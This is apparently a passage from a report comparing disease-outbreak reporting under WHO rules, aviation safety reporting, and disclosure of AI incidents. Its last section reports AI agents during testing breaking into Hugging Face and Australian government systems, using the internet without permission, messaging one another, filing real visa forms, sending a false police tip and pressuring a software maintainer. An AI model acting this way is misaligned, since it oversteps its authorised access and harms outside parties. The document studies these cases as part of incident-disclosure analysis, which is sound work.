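The 2005 regulations were also meant to discourage unnecessary restrictions. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) found that close to 25% of countries imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's advice in both the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 and the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. During H1N1, 47 countries did so. Several banned American pork, and the United States warned them to stop but does not seem to have punished any of them.

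WHO's declaration of an emergency may itself prompt countries to close their borders. Only two countries restricted travel over Ebola before WHO declared an emergency in August 2014, although the epidemic had already been severe for weeks. Almost half of the countries that eventually imposed restrictions did so within about two weeks of the declaration. Worsnop found the same pattern after accounting for the severity of the outbreak and the amount of media coverage. Still, governments may have reacted to the same alarming events that persuaded WHO to act, and data from a single epidemic cannot fully separate the two explanations.

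If declarations do provoke restrictions, WHO has a reason to delay them. *Emails* (Cheng and Satter, 2015), an Associated Press report on internal WHO emails, shows that staff raised the possibility of an Ebola emergency two months before WHO declared one. WHO delayed at least partly because it feared what a declaration might do to the affected countries. Guinea's government was also resisting greater international attention to the outbreak, according to the BMJ.

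WHO could do more to discourage countries from ignoring its advice. The 2005 regulations let it publish the names of countries that impose excessive measures, but it did not use this power during H1N1 or Ebola. Worsnop thinks WHO's reluctance is understandable, since it depends on the same governments for money and cooperation.

### Could not detect, or would not tell?

A late report does not always mean that a government withheld information. In Guinea, Ebola had been spreading for at least three months before anyone identified it, according to Time, and news of the diagnosis then took more than a week to get from a Guinean village to WHO's headquarters in Geneva. WHO received official notification in March 2014. By February 2016, the epidemic had caused more than 28,000 cases and over 11,000 deaths (Busby, Grépin and Youde, *Ebola*, 2016). Guinea's resistance to publicity came later, so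 it cannot explain why the outbreak went unreported for the first three months.

For H1N1, WHO declared an emergency 13 days after Mexico notified it, compared with more than four months for Ebola. On 12 April 2009, Mexico told WHO's regional office about a flu-like outbreak in the state of Veracruz that had begun some weeks earlier. On 25 April, WHO declared the first emergency under the new regulations.

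Poor countries often take a long time to detect outbreaks. *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* found a median of 29 days from the start of an outbreak to its detection, and 30 days from detection to an official declaration. Tests to confirm the disease took a median of 23 days from detection, so the delay in declaring outbreaks may be partly due to slow testing rather than reluctance. The time to detection is based on only 16 outbreaks, and some of the later figures are based on fewer.

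In *Concealing Disease* (2019), Worsnop tested whether governments report outbreaks late because they are unable or unwilling to report sooner. Using data on how promptly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, she examined whether the threat of trade and travel barriers lengthened delays. She found evidence that unwillingness as well as inability leads to late reports. This matters because most international programmes concentrate on laboratories, staff and training, which address inability. However, such datasets cannot record why a particular government waited, so researchers have to infer motives from which countries are slow.

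Interviews and surveys give a more direct view, at least of local officials. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 people who had trained or were training as field epidemiologists and interviewed 16 of them. Half of those surveyed said that a lack of staff had a high impact on reporting, more than for any other barrier. But respondents also described pressure from economic and reputational concerns. Only 14 of the 27 training programmes and networks contacted passed on the survey, and programmes in more secretive countries may have been less willing to do so, in which case the survey understates the effect of political pressure.

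Countries with a freer press report outbreaks faster. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared official WHO reports with those on an independent email service and found a similar association with civil liberties. Journalists could speed up reporting by finding outbreaks that officials have missed or by making it pointless for officials to hide one, and these associations fit both explanations.

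Where clinics and laboratories are scarce, governments probably report late mainly because they cannot detect or identify outbreaks. Unwillingness to report matters more once officials have identified the disease. But unwillingness can also reduce capacity. In Laxminarayan and Malani's model, a government that expects to lose by reporting spends less on surveillance, and an outsider who later examines the delay will see only a lack of equipment. Money for laboratories would help such a country less than donors expect.

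### When WHO can publish without consent

Since 2005 WHO has been able to use information from news media, laboratories, charities and other non-government sources. It must first ask the country to verify the information, and the country has 24 hours to give an initial reply. If the country refuses to cooperate, WHO may tell other governments what it knows "when justified by the magnitude of the public health risk". Member states had long resisted giving WHO this independence. Many objected in 1970 when its director-general announced a cholera outbreak in Guinea that the country's government had not reported.

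Ge built a formal model of how this power affects disclosure. It has three players: the government of the country with the outbreak, WHO, and a group of powerful countries such as the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Only the government and WHO know whether the outbreak is severe. The powerful countries see what those two disclose, then decide how much help to send and how far to close their borders.

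Their response depends on α, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the affected country is tied to them. If they believe that the outbreak is severe with probability μ, they provide help m and impose restrictions b:

m = μ(1 + α)/γ

b = (μ − α)/λ, or zero if this is negative

Here γ and λ measure how costly help and restrictions are to the powerful countries (this λ is unrelated to the one in Laxminarayan and Malani's model). The powerful countries give more help to a country they have close ties with, because they suffer when it does. They also impose fewer restrictions on it, because cutting it off disrupts their own economies.

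Suppose, using invented numbers, that a severe outbreak does damage of 1 to a country that gets no help. If a well-connected country discloses the outbreak, help removes 0.7 of the damage and restrictions add 0.1, so it loses 0.4 in total and gains by reporting. If an isolated country discloses it, help removes only 0.4 and restrictions add 0.6, for a total loss of 1.2, so it prefers to stay silent and lose 1.

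If WHO will publish the information anyway, the isolated country loses 1.2 whether or not it reports. It also loses a little reputation if WHO contradicts it, so it may as well report. Ge therefore predicted that the 2005 reform would increase reporting mainly among isolated countries, since well-connected ones already had reason to report.

To test this, Ge counted the official outbreak reports on WHO's website for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. Ge measured a country's isolation by how differently it voted from the United States at the United Nations. After 2005, reporting by countries distant from the United States rose relative to reporting by countries close to it. Distance from China or Russia had no such effect. The increase was clearest for diseases that pose a risk to travellers, which are the most likely to lead to border restrictions.

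The direction of the result is fairly robust, but its size varies widely between analyses. One unit of distance from the United States is associated with an increase of about 8% in the simplest analysis and 38% in the one that allows most fully for each country's own trends. Both figures refer to the number of reports plus one, because about three-quarters of the country-years had no reports. The data measure how many reports appeared, not how soon. Ge checked whether isolated countries had suffered more outbreaks or issued more updates, and found that neither explained the increase.

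In the model, the reform also has a downside. Isolated countries, which previously hid their outbreaks and faced no restrictions, now disclose them and face strong restrictions with little help. Powerful countries are best placed to benefit, because they get earlier warnings and have little to fear from WHO's new power.

Covid-19 showed a further limit of that power. On 31 December 2019 WHO's office in China found a notice about cases of pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and an email service for disease reports carried the news the same day. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January, and China replied on 3 January, missing the 24-hour deadline in the regulations. WHO's early statements gave the impression that China had reported the outbreak itself, but a fuller chronology that WHO published in mid-2020 showed that its own staff had found the notice.

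The Chinese government maintains that it informed WHO promptly and sent regular updates from 3 January. Its critics, including the US government, accused it of concealing the outbreak. What China disclosed in the following weeks matters more than a dispute over two or three days. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease, and the government did not confirm person-to-person spread until 20 January. Talwar and colleagues write that local delays in reporting the outbreak and its extent set back the global response by several weeks.

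Ge's model assumes that WHO knows how severe an outbreak is. In January 2020, WHO knew there was an outbreak in Wuhan but depended on China for most of the evidence about how the virus spread. Publishing what it had without China's consent would not have produced the missing evidence, and an open quarrel might have kept WHO from getting it. The power to publish works best when outsiders can establish the important facts themselves.

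### Omicron and the amendments of 2024

South Africa faced travel restrictions after it quickly reported a new variant of the Covid-19 virus to WHO on 24 November 2021. Its scientists and their colleagues in Botswana had found the variant by sequencing samples taken earlier that month. Two days after the report, WHO named the variant Omicron and Britain suspended flights from six southern African countries. The European Union and the United States soon imposed similar restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry said the restrictions were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

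Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. South Africa had looked harder for new variants than other countries had, so its report did not necessarily mean that it was more dangerous. Several of its neighbours also lost flights, though they had not reported a single case. In Laxminarayan and Malani's terms, those neighbours then had less to lose by reporting. But any country deciding whether to pay for sequencing could see that South Africa had lost flights after reporting what it found.

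Member states soon began negotiating changes to the regulations. Many of the draft proposals dealt with weak surveillance and the fear of restrictions, according to Think Global Health. Ge writes that the United States wanted countries to share more information and WHO to pass it on more readily, while some African countries worried about border restrictions and their sovereignty.

Governments amended the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024. The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out the regulations. They also set up a mechanism to find money for poorer countries and required WHO to help members obtain vaccines and other medical products. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them. The United States did so in July 2025, arguing that they would let WHO interfere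 in national health policy. Italy and Israel also rejected them.

The amendments could make reporting more attractive by increasing the help a country can expect, although the mechanism does not guarantee any particular country a payment. They do much less to reduce the losses that reporting can cause. A country that reports a new variant today has no assurance that others will keep their borders open and no right to compensation if they close them.

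The amendments also do not penalise countries for failing to report outbreaks. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, suggested in 2021 that sanctions might be worth exploring. Laxminarayan and Malani had already pointed out that further trade restrictions would add little, because WHO usually learns of a hidden outbreak only after it has become an epidemic, when the country has already lost much of its trade. WHO could threaten to withdraw aid instead, but few governments would want to withhold medical aid from a population during an epidemic.

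In *COVID-19 and International Law* (2020), the legal scholar David Fidler discussed whether China should compensate other countries. He argued that governments have long avoided holding each other legally responsible for the spread of disease because an outbreak can begin anywhere, and a government that accuses another may later be accused itself. The same reasoning makes governments unlikely to agree to sanctions for late reporting or to apply them consistently. Sanctions could also prolong a delay, since a government that has already missed the deadline would incriminate itself by reporting.

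## How aviation persuades people to report their own errors

A pilot who reports a mistake to the aviation regulator has much the same problem as a government that is late in reporting an outbreak, because the report also admits fault. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can fine pilots and suspend their licences. For fifty years it has encouraged them to report their mistakes to NASA instead, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and does not tell the FAA who wrote the reports.

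### Why NASA receives the reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which independently investigates accidents, found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline, United, warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that there was no system for warning pilots at other companies. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, United had also told the FAA that some crews found the wording of approach clearances confusing, but the FAA did not know what to do with the information.

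In 1975 the FAA started its own reporting programme. It promised not to discipline people who reported promptly, unless the event involved an accident, a crime, recklessness or gross negligence. According to AOPA, the programme had received no reports after six months. *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which Reynard wrote while he was director of the ASRS, explains that people in aviation had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules. The main pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

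NASA employed researchers who studied human error in aviation, and it had no power to punish anyone. It opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in the first quarter, as Billings, a NASA researcher, recorded at the time. The FAA had offered to waive penalties under both the ASRS and its own earlier scheme, so sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA probably explains much of the difference in the number of reports.

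### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs above the altitude the controller assigned. She has ten days to send NASA a report, online or by post. The top of the form is an "identification strip" with her name and contact details.

Two analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA's analysts are current or retired pilots and former controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. They decide how urgent the report is and combine it with any others about the same event. If something is unclear, an analyst may call the pilot.

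NASA then stamps the identification strip with the date and returns it to the pilot without keeping a copy. Analysts delete the names of people and companies from the report, and NASA eventually destroys the original. The pilot now holds the only proof that she reported, which she will need if the FAA takes action against her.

If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without identifying details, to whoever can correct it. For example, after a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an open one. NASA cannot order anyone to act. Recipients answered 108 of the first 130 alerts, but between 1999 and 2006 the yearly response rate was 24% to 36%, according to NASA. Some recipients may have fixed the problem without replying.

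Analysts select reports for detailed coding and add them to a searchable public database. NASA reprints instructive reports in a monthly newsletter. When Reynard was director, each reporter got back the identification strip with a letter of thanks, blank forms and the latest newsletter. He thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results.

### What the waiver covers

The FAA gives people who report two kinds of protection. The first, which lawyers call use immunity, prevents it from using a report to NASA, or anything derived from one, as evidence in an enforcement case. The second applies when the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, for instance from a controller. It may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she meets the conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

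- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacked the competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The third condition limits how often a pilot can benefit from the waiver. She may send NASA as many reports as she likes, but once the FAA has recorded a violation, the waiver will not cover another one for five years. Reports of accidents and crimes are not confidential. NASA forwards accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the reporter's name attached.

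In the reporting inequality, an organisation that reports suffers a loss, L_r, that it might have avoided by staying silent. The pilot is better off because her report does not make the FAA more likely to discover her error, and it reduces the penalty if the FAA does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the FAA has a 10% chance of discovering the error and that a suspension would cost her $20,000 in pay. Silence then has an expected cost of $2,000, while reporting only takes the time to fill in a form, so she gains by reporting even if she doesn't care about anyone else's safety.

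The FAA narrowed the original, more generous waiver in July 1979 after a dispute over whether it was needed at all. Reynard believed that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. He also thought that a reporting system could succeed without the waiver, but not without use immunity. Reporting grew after the change, from about 400 reports a month in the early days to more than 8,800 in 2023.

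### Airline programmes and pooled data

Several other systems collect safety information in American aviation, and they protect different people.

| System | What it collects | Who is protected |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Voluntary reports from anyone in aviation | Individuals, from FAA penalties for inadvertent violations |
| Employee programmes at airlines and in air traffic control | Voluntary reports from staff | Staff whose reports are accepted, from discipline |
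| Flight-data monitoring | Recordings from aircraft | Airlines and their crews, from FAA penalties except for crimes and deliberate acts |
| Pooled industry analysis | Staff reports, flight data and radar records | Contributing companies, from exposure of their own figures |
| Accident investigation | Evidence from accidents and serious incidents | Nobody has a waiver or a promise of anonymity |

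At an airline with an employee reporting programme, a committee of managers, union representatives and FAA officials reads each report. Unlike the ASRS, this system lets the employer and the regulator learn about the event, so the pilot must rely on their promise not to punish her. But it also means that people who can change the airline's procedures hear about the problem directly. The committee rejects reports that appear to involve gross negligence, crime, drug or alcohol abuse, or deliberate falsehood. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme, and another arrangement links their reports to pilots' reports of the same event.

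In flight-data monitoring, airlines analyse recordings from their aircraft for signs of trouble, such as a collision-avoidance alarm. This lets them find events even when the crew does not report them.

Since 2007 airlines have pooled much of this material through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). MITRE, a non-profit research company, removes identifying details and returns combined figures, which let an airline compare its record with the industry's. The programme grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. Only contributors can see the combined proprietary data, which gives companies a reason to join. This restriction also keeps out people who might notice a danger. Even the NTSB can request data only in connection with particular airline accidents, and it needs the approval of the programme's board both to get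 the data and to publish it.

Accidents are treated differently because an airline can hardly hide a crash. The chance of discovery, q, is close to 1, so investigators do not need to offer a waiver to hear about it. Congress has charged the NTSB with investigating every civil aviation accident (Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

### Whether reporting made flying safer

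By April 2026 the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received over 2.3 million reports. Of the 8,846 it received in February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 and mechanics sent 260. Reynard wrote in the mid-1990s that more than 70% of reports involved human error, and that most people who filed reports were frank about their own mistakes.

The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from individual repairs such as the one at Los Angeles, where records show how a report led to an alert and then to new paint. In the system's first three months, recipients were acting on 70 of the 108 alerts they answered. NASA also credits the ASRS with a part in much larger changes, including the 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit at critical stages of flight, the training that teaches crews to work together and question each other, and the collision-avoidance equipment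 that airliners now carry. However, NASA is describing its own programme, and well-known crashes in the 1970s also pushed regulators and airlines towards these changes.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many accidents the reports prevented, and NASA calls the number "unknowable". No accident in American aviation between November 2001 and January 2025 killed as many as 67 people, but aircraft, simulators and warning systems have all improved since the ASRS began. The system also opened to the whole country at once, so there is no group of similar airlines without it to compare against.

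The number of reports cannot settle the question either. Reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. An increase could mean that flying has become more dangerous, that there are more flights, or that more people trust NASA. The FAA warns that nobody verifies most reports, that many similar events go unreported, and that some people report mainly to reduce their blame. It therefore advises against using the reports to measure trends, though it considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

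### The collision near Washington in January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter had been following a charted route along the river that passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying this route at 200 feet over the eastern bank would have been about 75 feet below a jet descending normally towards that runway.

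The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports that before the collision, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of these encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. Many of the 15,214 encounters may have been routine, since controllers often let helicopter pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight.

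Pilots had also reported the danger. Between February 2020 and October 2024, they filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport through their airlines' programmes. (The number of closest encounters is also 85, by coincidence.) In April 2024, a pilot told the ASRS that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below his airliner without any warning from air traffic control, and he asked for better separation along the river.

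Those 85 reports were among 16,116 that pilots had filed about the airport, and the usual measures of risk did not make the airport stand out. Analysts at the FAA and ASIAS did not examine helicopters separately from other traffic. Collision-avoidance equipment had issued commands to climb or descend on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the equipment does not issue these commands to an aircraft descending below 900 feet, so the figures did not include encounters at the height where the two aircraft collided.

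The companies and pilots involved also did not receive much of the information. PSA Airlines could not see the FAA's radar-based records of how close aircraft had come to each other. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, and its own database contained no near misses from the area. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

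The FAA had access to most of the data. Its automated system flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the staff who reviewed them focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. They classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period.

The 85 very close encounters among 944,179 flights are easier to pick out with hindsight, but the FAA, which had the power to act, had also received a much more specific warning that identified both the place and the remedy. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group, which proposed moving or closing this part of the helicopter route. More senior managers did not adopt the proposal, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The FAA also refused to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter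 chart, saying the term referred to movements on the ground.

Some information may never have entered the system. A former quality-control specialist at the airport's control tower told the NTSB that managers often discouraged staff from reporting aircraft that had come too close to each other, because the reports made the tower "look bad". She said she had faced retaliation for raising safety concerns. The tower's operations manager disagreed and called its safety culture "robust", though he also testified that controllers were under constant pressure to "make it work". The NTSB largely sided with the specialist. Its findings on the FAA's air traffic organisation, which Price presented to the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), include fear of retaliation for raising safety issues.

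Of the eight steps from event to prevention, the early ones had often succeeded but the later ones had failed. The NTSB found that the probable cause included the position of the helicopter route and the FAA's failure to review its data and to act on recommendations. It recommended that the FAA define a close encounter, publish a database of such encounters and promptly notify everyone involved in one. The FAA removed the dangerous part of the route from its charts in March 2025, about six weeks after the collision.

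### How AI differs

The ASRS waiver works because a pilot's main fear is losing her licence, and the FAA can promise not to suspend it. AI incident reports would mostly come from companies, which also fear lawsuits, lost customers and giving information to competitors. A regulator can waive its own fines, as the FAA does for some airlines that disclose and correct their violations, but it cannot prevent customers from leaving.

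For AI companies, the pooled data in ASIAS is a closer model than the ASRS. But an airline can hide its figures among those of 44 others, while there are so few frontier AI developers that readers could often guess which one had reported an incident. A system like the ASRS, which a proposal called SAFE would copy for AI, may be more useful to individual employees. An engineer who fears for her promotion could report to an outside body that would keep her name from her employer.

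The waiver's limits would also be harder to apply to AI incidents. Mishearing an altitude is plainly inadvertent, but an AI incident may follow from a company's decision to release a model or run a test with some safeguards off, and lawyers could dispute whether the result was inadvertent. Aviation can exclude accidents from the waiver because the NTSB will investigate them anyway. Without independent investigation of AI incidents, the same exclusion could leave the public dependent on the company's own account of the worst ones.

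Aviation events also fall into familiar types. Pilots have been missing assigned altitudes for decades, so an experienced analyst can recognise the error and compare it with thousands of others. Reynard noted that reports which seemed trivial on their own could together reveal a serious problem. Comparing reports is harder with AI, because developers replace their models every few months and a new model may fail in a way that fits no existing category. Analysts would have to keep revising the categories, and would more often need to ask the developer what had happened.

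Publishing incident reports is also riskier for AI than for aviation. NASA can tell everyone about a misleading chart or a badly marked taxiway, because pilots who know about it are safer. Details of a dangerous capability found in an AI model could help someone use the model to do harm, so a public database would have to leave out some of the information that other developers and governments most need.

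## Where the time goes between an AI incident and its disclosure

An air crash is usually public within hours, but an AI incident can stay unknown for months to everyone outside the company whose model caused it, and sometimes to the company too. Companies and governments have published enough about several incidents in 2026 to show where the time went. Some of it passed before anyone found the incident (detection), some between finding it and telling the people affected (the decision to tell), and some after the message had arrived but before it reached someone who could act on it (routing).

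### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The models that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's hacking test were working as agents, meaning they used software tools to carry out tasks on their own. According to OpenAI's technical report, some of them reached the internet on 8 July 2026 and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They were looking for the answers to the test. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they carried out roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days.

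Hugging Face noticed the attack within days and announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI system had carried it out. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI understood its own part in the attack.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs OpenAI's side from a talk the company gave at a security conference. On 16 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later it found suspicious activity on its own systems. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials that its investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised that the attacker was its own models, and it told the public the next day.

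OpenAI found the activity eight days after the break-in began, told Hugging Face a day later and told everyone else the day after that. But it had seen earlier signs of trouble. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the hacking test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. After a second alert on 5 July, staff shut down a compromised internal system and restarted the tests two days later.

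OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. After the alert of 27 June, the company took 22 days to recognise how serious the problem was. The monitoring tool had worked, but the people who read the alert treated it as a side effect of a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why the agents acted as they did.

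### Other incidents during testing

Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The three companies may have been told sooner.

An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, some in May and some in August. Anthropic had told it to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted that. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and made it public in October.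 Because the model was still filing in August, Anthropic had either not noticed the May applications or not managed to stop the model from filing more.

Anthropic disclosed another episode the same month. One of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic found out in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that Anthropic had taken roughly two months to detect and report the incident.

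Government evaluators have had incidents too. In July, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted, and in October it published an analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

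The table compares these cases with the Australian one. All dates are in 2026, and a dash marks a date missing from the cited accounts.

| Incident | Event | Found by developer or tester | Affected party told | Made public | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (whose models) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
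| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare statistics | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister, after OpenAI's notice |
| Gemini and three companies | – | – | – | Nearly two months later | Google, after a newspaper's enquiry |
| Anthropic's model and the visa forms | May and August | – | – | October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's model and the Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | October | Anthropic |
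| UK AI Security Institute's test | July | – | – | By October | The institute |

### The Australian case day by day

The Australian delay is the best documented of these, because a minister released almost 100 pages of the government's correspondence in November after a senator asked for it. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out the timeline.

OpenAI had asked an experimental model, which it did not intend to release, to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a website where Services Australia publishes figures on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it gained access to parts of the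 system that were closed to the public. Neither OpenAI nor the government found any sign that it had seen anyone's medical records.

Nobody noticed the activity at four Australian public bodies when it happened. OpenAI found it in a review of earlier training and testing that began after the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI dates the discovery to mid-August, and the released documents show that its security team had written up the Medicare incident by 12 August.

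At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public, offering to brief the agency and supply evidence. Staff opened the message during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They spent the following Monday and Tuesday testing whether the weakness OpenAI described was real. On 15 September they confirmed it and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. According to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny, Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

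| Period | Days | State of affairs |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody had found the access |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew and was investigating |
| 10 to 11 September | 1 | The email lay unread |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 | Services Australia was checking the weakness |
| 15 to 22 September | 7 | Word was spreading within the government, but Services Australia had not contacted OpenAI |
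| 22 to 24 September | 2 | OpenAI had briefed officials, but the public did not know |

Of the 97 days, 56% passed before OpenAI discovered the incident, 30% while OpenAI knew and the Australian government did not, and 14% after the email arrived. OpenAI may have found the incident some days before writing it up, so the 56% is an upper limit and the 30% a lower limit.

### Why the reported delays differ

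News outlets have described the same delay as "a month" and as "nearly three months". Fischer and Presta counted from the day OpenAI found the incident and got a month. The Associated Press counted from the day of the access, and Fortune ran its story, *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), under a summary saying that OpenAI had "waited nearly three months" to disclose the incident. The count is correct, but "waited" is misleading because OpenAI did not know about the incident for most of that time. The month is the relevant figure for judging OpenAI's candour, while the three months show how long people who used the website were in danger.

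The Associated Press added to the confusion by first dating the access to 18 July, as in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), and later correcting it to 18 June. Counting from the July date gives a gap of less than two months.

The widely repeated figure of 84 days from access to notice is one day too long, because it counts from an American date, 18 June, to an Australian one, 10 September. The agent got in at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's email reached Australia on 10 September, when it was still 9 September in the United States. The gap was 83 days by either country's calendar. Taking the "mid-August" discovery date to mean 15 August puts 58 of the 84 days before discovery and 26 after it, which makes OpenAI's part of the delay look a little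 shorter than the documents show.

### Waiting for a complete account

OpenAI said it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation, but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It apologised for what its models had done and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026.

Waiting had some merit, because a notice sent on the first day might have reported a break-in where there was none. OpenAI was searching through billions of runs, and not everything it found was a breach. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded seems to have been public. At Victoria's health department, OpenAI could not tell whether the department had meant the information to be accessible.

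But after at least 29 days the account was still incomplete and inaccurate. In its five-paragraph email, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In a statement later the same month, quoted by Gibson, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Services Australia would have been better off with a short warning in August and a correction afterwards, the kind of notice Wei and Heim recommend for severe incidents.

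An early warning would also have let the agency protect itself. Its staff were working on repairs by 14 September, 33 days after OpenAI had written up the incident. During that time, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it. OpenAI had moved much faster in July. One day after staff found the damage, it told a software maker about a flaw that its agents had exploited. Security teams know the routine for reporting flaws to software makers well, but they had no such routine for telling a foreign government what a model had done to its website.

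Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice and that the way it did so was unacceptable. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* that his government set up a taskforce to investigate, review cyber incidents involving AI and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. The inquiry would also cover why Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, played down the harm, calling the information "not particularly sensitive", but said that the agent had climbed a fence nobody had asked it to climb. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the incident. Altman may not have known of it by then.

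After the apology, the government softened its tone, and Albanese described OpenAI as constructive and open in its dealings since the breach became public (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026). Kwon said OpenAI should have alerted the government sooner and promised immediate reporting in future (Dynamic Business, *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*).

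### Which delay matters most

Three of the incidents have dates for both discovery and notice, and in all three the developer took longer to find the incident than to tell the affected party. For Hugging Face, discovery took eight days and notice took one. For Australia, discovery took at most 54 days and notice took at least 29. For the Philadelphia police, discovery took about two months or more, and notice took a week or two. Judging by this small sample, better detection would save the most time.

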